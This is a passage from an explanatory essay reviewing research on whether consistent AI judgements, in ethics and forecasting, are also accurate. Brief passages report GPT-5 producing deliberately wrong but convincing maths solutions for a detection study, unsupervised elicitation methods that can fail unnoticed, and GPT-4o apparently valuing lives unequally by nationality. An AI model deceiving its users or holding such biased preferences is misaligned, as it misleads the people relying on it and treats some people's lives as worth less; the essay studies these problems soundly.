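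When the two versions of a dilemma really are alike, a model's inconsistency sets a minimum for its error rate. If reversing the order of two reasons changes its recommendation in 22% of dilemmas, then at least 11% of its recommendations across both orders are wrong, by the same arithmetic as for the ethics committee member. This assumes that each dilemma has one correct answer, which many designers of these tests doubt.

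### Scoring models without an answer key

*Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, surveys 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often supplied by paid online workers. Consistency featured in 28. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched a particular answer.

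Snoswell and colleagues argue that fixed answers are the wrong standard except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, since there are many ways to combine people's opinions and the result can be incoherent. Suppose three raters agree that it is wrong to keep a sow in a narrow stall if, and only if, her suffering is severe and the benefit is minor. If one rater accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, then a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also denies that keeping her there is wrong.

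| | Is the suffering severe? | Is the benefit minor? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority isn't. A model that matched the majority on every question would get full marks and contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask of a model what people in a diverse society ask of each other, which is to be reasonable. They propose four standards:

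- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
- It can give adequate reasons for them.
- It treats morally similar situations alike.
- When it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

They see cooperation as the main benefit. If a chatbot responds to the same reasons in the same way each time, the nurse can learn how it will handle a case and where she needs to be careful. Researchers can measure this predictability without deciding who is right about the man with dementia.

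They can also test whether a model's stated reasons produce its verdicts. If a chatbot advises the hospital to operate because the man asked for it in writing, a written request should carry similar weight when a woman in the same position makes one. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably didn't produce the verdict. None of the 69 papers investigated whether models' justifications grounded their verdicts. Nearly all of them also gave models already summarised cases, a weakness that Kilov and colleagues tried to address with their cluttered stories.

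Two chatbots could meet all four standards and still give the nurse opposite advice. Snoswell and colleagues accept this because they think many questions have several reasonable answers. A moral realist could reply that if the operation is either permissible or not, at least one chatbot is wrong, and their scores don't show which.

Setting the acceptable range also requires moral judgement. Everyone would exclude a model that approved of murder for fun, but somebody has to decide whether approving of the narrow stalls is reasonable. People tend to set the range to include the disagreements they are used to. In South Carolina in 1822, a panel of respected ministers and planters would have judged Richard Furman's defence of slavery well within the range.

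## Does making a model more consistent make its verdicts more accurate?

Two equally consistent chatbots can give the nurse opposite advice about the man with dementia, and she can't look up which is right. Forecasts are easier to study because researchers can wait and see what happens. There is good evidence that consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, but much weaker evidence that becoming more consistent makes a forecaster more accurate.

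### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built forecasters from eight language models and asked them about events that took place after the models' training. They took 242 questions from prediction websites and had a model write another 1,000 from news articles. They then generated logically related questions for each of ten consistency checks. Under one check, the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Under another, the chance of rain multiplied by the chance that a match is cancelled if it rains must equal the chance of both. They measured inconsistency by how much a bettor could be certain of winning by exploiting the inconsistent forecasts.

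They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores across forecasters. A positive number means that the more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate.

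| Consistency check | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two events and the chance of at least one | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Two events and the chance of one given the other | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. Someone who gives everything a 50% chance passes the check on opposites but fails the one about rain and the match, because half of a half is a quarter, not a half. That may be partly why the second check was a better guide to accuracy.

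Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They also tested few forecasters. They mention a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to reworded questions.

Researchers tested whether consistency itself helps by altering GPT-4o mini's forecasts. They asked the model several related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a bettor would have used to profit from its inconsistencies. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used to alter them, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

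### What happens when two forecasts clash?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by five has also won by one, so these can't both be right. The smallest correction is to make both 45%. But if the right figures were 40% and 30%, this would make the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

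The correction does guarantee a lower total squared error for the two forecasts, whatever the election result. This follows from the geometry of squared distances. The total falls from 0.61 to 0.505 if the candidate wins by three points, but only to 0.605 if she wins by ten.

The guarantee requires certainty about how the two questions are related, which is much harder to get in ethics. Suppose the dog owner is 90% sure that a narrow cage is wrong for a dog and 10% sure that it is wrong for a pig. Changing both figures to 50% reduces her total error if the cases are alike, but raises it from 0.02 to 0.5 if the cage is wrong for the dog and fine for the pig.

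Yuan and colleagues used 1,587 questions to test several ways of reconciling forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The Brier scores in the table below cover only those questions, not the related ones they had added, so even the smallest correction could have made the score worse. Their own method was to train a smaller model on past questions with known outcomes. This model received the forecasts for a group of related questions and GPT-5.1's reasoning about each, and was penalized for inconsistency during training.

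| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

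(The last column covers only probabilities that should add up to 100%.)

The two methods that removed every inconsistency either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Without the penalty, the trained model was much less consistent but about as accurate. Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning instead left the model almost as consistent but erased most of its gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues think the reasoning is what lets a model be both consistent and accurate, because it contains the evidence behind each forecast. Similarly, when two of the nurse's verdicts conflict, she could go back over what she knows about both patients.

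### Looking for truth inside a model

The trained model learned from events that had already happened. Other researchers have tried to find out what a model knows without giving it any correct answers. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They presented each claim to a model in two versions, one labelled true and the other false, and recorded the model's internal activity. They then looked for a simple formula that turns this activity into a number between 0 and 1. The formula had to meet two conditions:

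- The numbers for the two versions of a claim add up to 1.
- One number is close to 1 and the other close to 0.

A formula that detects truth would meet both conditions, but in 2023 Farquhar and colleagues proved that formulas unrelated to truth can meet them too. Such a formula can use any yes-or-no feature of a claim, such as whether it mentions a pig. If the claim does, the formula gives 1 to the version labelled true and 0 to the version labelled false. If it doesn't, the formula does the reverse. The two numbers always add up to 1 and are never close to 0.5, so the formula gets a perfect score. In their experiments, the search sometimes found another prominent feature of the text, such as the opinion of a character in it, instead of what was true.

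A formula that detects most writers' opinions would be especially hard to spot in ethics. If most writers in a model's training text approved of narrow stalls, that formula would be just as consistent as one that detected what is right.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by asking for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that a model can predict from one another. To check a label, the algorithm hides it, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records how likely the model finds the hidden one. The score for the whole set is:

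score = α × (sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

The number α sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions, and usually starts at 50. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm works like this:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it whichever label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
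3. If two labels contradict each other, for instance because two different answers to the same sum are both "true", it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best-scoring one.
4. It keeps the new labels if the total score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it sometimes keeps them anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on, so that an early mistake doesn't trap it.
5. It repeats this many times, and the researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

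The table compares the results with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels that people or the benchmark supplied.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53% | 68% | 66% |
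| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | not tested | 80% | 81% |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, but avoiding contradictions wasn't the main reason for them. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability matters most. When they removed the consistency rule from the task about misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately. But the rule was crucial for comparing replies, because without it the search almost always gave every pair the same label. The people they recruited for the blog task were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

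The method also fails when the model doesn't already have the right concept. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, since nothing about poetry in general would reveal this reader's taste. If hardly anyone has written about the correct moral view, the search will probably miss it and settle on a more familiar view, whose verdicts also predict one another.

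Accuracy meant something different in each task. A maths solution is right or wrong whatever people think of it, but in the third task the correct reply was the one a majority of four people had chosen. Wen and colleagues also used their method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another AI model trained to predict which responses are preferable, so a higher safety score showed that this model rated the assistant's answers more highly, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct maths solution.

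*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this general kind on harder data. All of them could pick out some other prominent feature instead of truth, which was Farquhar and colleagues' worry about the earlier search. They were also often overconfident about normative questions, which ask what is good or what people ought to do. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but didn't solve the problem. The paper suggests that earlier results may have been too optimistic because researchers used idealised data, and warns that when nobody has the correct answers, a method can fail without anyone noticing.

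### Why might coherence lead to accuracy?

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why a model can improve with no new answers to learn from. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of the set's probability according to a model. They calculate that probability by multiplying the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

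In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular on fries, each at 35%. But only 17.5% of people combine mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, and a model that answered each question separately would miss that mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair.

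This is a much stronger requirement than avoiding contradictions. Street's perfectly consistent Caligula would probably score badly, and much worse than a conventional set of opinions, because very little human writing resembles his views. Coherence in this sense draws on the testimony in a model's training text, so there is more reason to trust it as a guide to the truth than consistency alone, at least where that testimony is good.

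The link to accuracy comes from statistics. The more probable a set of answers is, the fewer bits (ones and zeros) a computer needs to describe it. There are only so many short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to match a lot of known answers by luck. Suppose we know the answers to *N* questions chosen at random, and that describing the set takes *B* bits. With 95% probability, the set's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by no more than:

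√((2*B* + 5.8) ÷ 2*N*)

With 1,000 known answers, a set that takes 20 bits to describe can be off by at most 15 percentage points, and a set that takes 100 bits can be off by at most 32 points. The formula sets no limit when there are no known answers.

Qiu and colleagues reply that the model has in effect already seen many known answers in its training text. They prove that the guarantee is strongest for the model that most closely approximates the process generating the correct answers, and they recommend models trained on as much text as possible. That recommendation makes sense for geography, since people who write down the capital of France usually get it right, but in ethics it assumes that people's writing is a good guide to what is right, and whether it is a good guide is much of what we wanted to find out.

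The proof has other limits, most of which Qiu and colleagues point out themselves:

- It concerns a guaranteed minimum in the worst case, so another method could still do better in practice, and they haven't run that comparison.
- It assumes that the order in which a model receives examples makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models.
- Their explanation of why it works to maximise coherence alone, without also checking known answers, is a conjecture.

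In one experiment, researchers repeatedly resampled a small model's answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers. After 40 rounds, its accuracy had risen from 25% to 36%. On 200 separate problems, it rose from about 30% to 40%. But the researchers had to keep mixing in answers based on the model's original context, because otherwise some runs collapsed. They suspect that those runs had settled on answers that were highly coherent but poor.

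In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones. A tiny model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged each solution separately. The honest ones scored higher on how well solutions to related problems supported each other. The researchers suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid truths that would expose it, so it looks odd beside solutions to similar problems.

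Unlike a mathematical error, a moral error may never contradict something everyone accepts. Qiu and colleagues argue that incoherence with new observations has almost always exposed wrong ideologies, and cite the conflict between slavery and the idea of universal human rights. But the claim that everyone has equal rights is a moral premise, not an observation, and a model trained only on the writing of people who rejected it would probably find the defence of slavery more coherent than the case for abolition. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether a model's training is enough to single out the best equilibrium.

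### Coherent preferences about whose life counts

Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that some models' preferences were both fairly coherent and hard to defend. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then assigned each outcome the value that best explained the choices. More capable models' choices fit a single scale of value better. On GPT-4o's scale, a life in the United States was worth less than a life in China, which was worth less than a life in Pakistan.

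Making biased preferences more consistent wouldn't make them fairer. Suppose a model treats one life in Pakistan as worth two in China, and one in China as worth two in the United States. To be consistent, it must also treat one life in Pakistan as worth four in the United States. If it had valued those two lives equally, it could become consistent by biasing the only comparison that had been unbiased.

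It is less clear that models really have these preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values were very unstable when the format changed, and that small changes in method could lead researchers to different conclusions. Forced choices are a particular problem because a model that values two lives equally still has to pick one. A slight habit, such as favouring whichever option comes first, can then look like a preference unless researchers allow for it. Even so, a scale that values lives unequally can be perfectly coherent, whether or not GPT-4o has one.

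### Accuracy as agreement with labels

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested whether more stable moral reasoning is more accurate. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each judged about 1,200 short scenarios in four steps. At each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, according to how much the reasoning drew on each. Huang and colleagues called the reasoning stable if the same theory received the most points at every step, which happened about one time in six.

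Stable reasoning led to the right answer 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% when the top theory changed at every step. Stable reasoning was 6.7 percentage points more accurate for GPT-5, but for Llama the least stable reasoning was 2.2 points more accurate.

Such small differences could have other causes. An easy case might lead a model both to stick to one theory and to answer correctly, without the stability improving its accuracy. The 100 points were also spread so evenly that the top theory could have fewer than 30, so a minor change in scoring could make stable reasoning look unstable. And a model can rely on Kant at every step in two similar cases yet give them opposite verdicts, an inconsistency this measure wouldn't detect.

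In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues told six OpenAI models which theory to use. The models got 60.8% of 100 scenarios right when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, and 53.4% when they had to stick to one. The second figure is an average over all five theories, so the best single theory may have done as well as a free choice. Still, the result counts against the idea that holding a model to any one theory improves its answers.

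An answer counted as "right" here if it matched the label in one of three collections of moral questions. In one collection, a model had to pick the action labelled moral. In another, it had to rate a situation from very bad to very good. The labels reflect human judgements, so the results show how well the models predicted what some people thought. If the labellers saw nothing wrong with narrow stalls, a model that condemned the stalls would lose marks even if it was correct.

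### Choosing a method where answers can be checked

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman that doesn't use moral labels. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. For example, one might give more weight to simple theories and another to fitting every observation, or one might rely on intuitions about cases and another on intuitions about principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers moral questions and trust their answers.

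Choosing the system that forecasts best is a better idea than choosing the most consistent one, because a system can't forecast well just by being consistent. It is like checking a telescope on a distant building before pointing it at the moon, since the method is tested on questions with checkable answers before it is used on others. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this may be the most promising plan for getting AI to reason well about philosophy, but warns that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about the others. He adds that a good method may not be enough without the right moral intuitions to start from.

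The essay raises a similar worry about the hope that superintelligent systems will be good philosophers by default. Careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system that started with wrong beliefs could stay wrong. In forecasting, a bad starting point eventually leads to bad predictions. But the dog owner's sister could start from the premise that only human suffering matters, forecast the price of bacon very accurately for forty years, and never get a reason to reconsider it.

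Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent systems might have better starting intuitions than people, since they presumably wouldn't share common human biases. People often fail to grasp large numbers, as in the kidney stone study, and a system that handled numbers properly would avoid that mistake. But it could count every pig in the country correctly and still misjudge how much a pig's suffering matters compared with a person's.

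Another plan in the essay is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. The systems that do best would grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, as they often seem to. The author admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might get equally high marks, in which case the grading wouldn't show which is right. He or she puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks it likely that AI would at least get closer to them than people do.

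The prospects for accurate verdicts look better if moral truth depends on what people would value after enough thought. A system could then practise by predicting how people's views will change when they learn more, and developers could check some of its predictions. Skill at these predictions would be directly relevant to moral questions. A realist who thinks everyone could reflect carefully and still be wrong would find those checks much less reassuring.

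Another difficulty with Shulman's proposal is deciding how strongly a system should favor simplicity. In the earlier example of ten verdicts about animals, how far to trust the simple principle depended heavily on how often such verdicts are mistaken. A system trained on precise laboratory measurements might learn to treat exceptions as real, while one trained on noisy opinion polls might learn to dismiss them as errors, and both could be excellent at their own subjects. A more flexible system would adjust to how noisy the data are, but to do this for the dog owner it would need an estimate of how often moral verdicts like hers are wrong, which it can't learn from polls or measurements.
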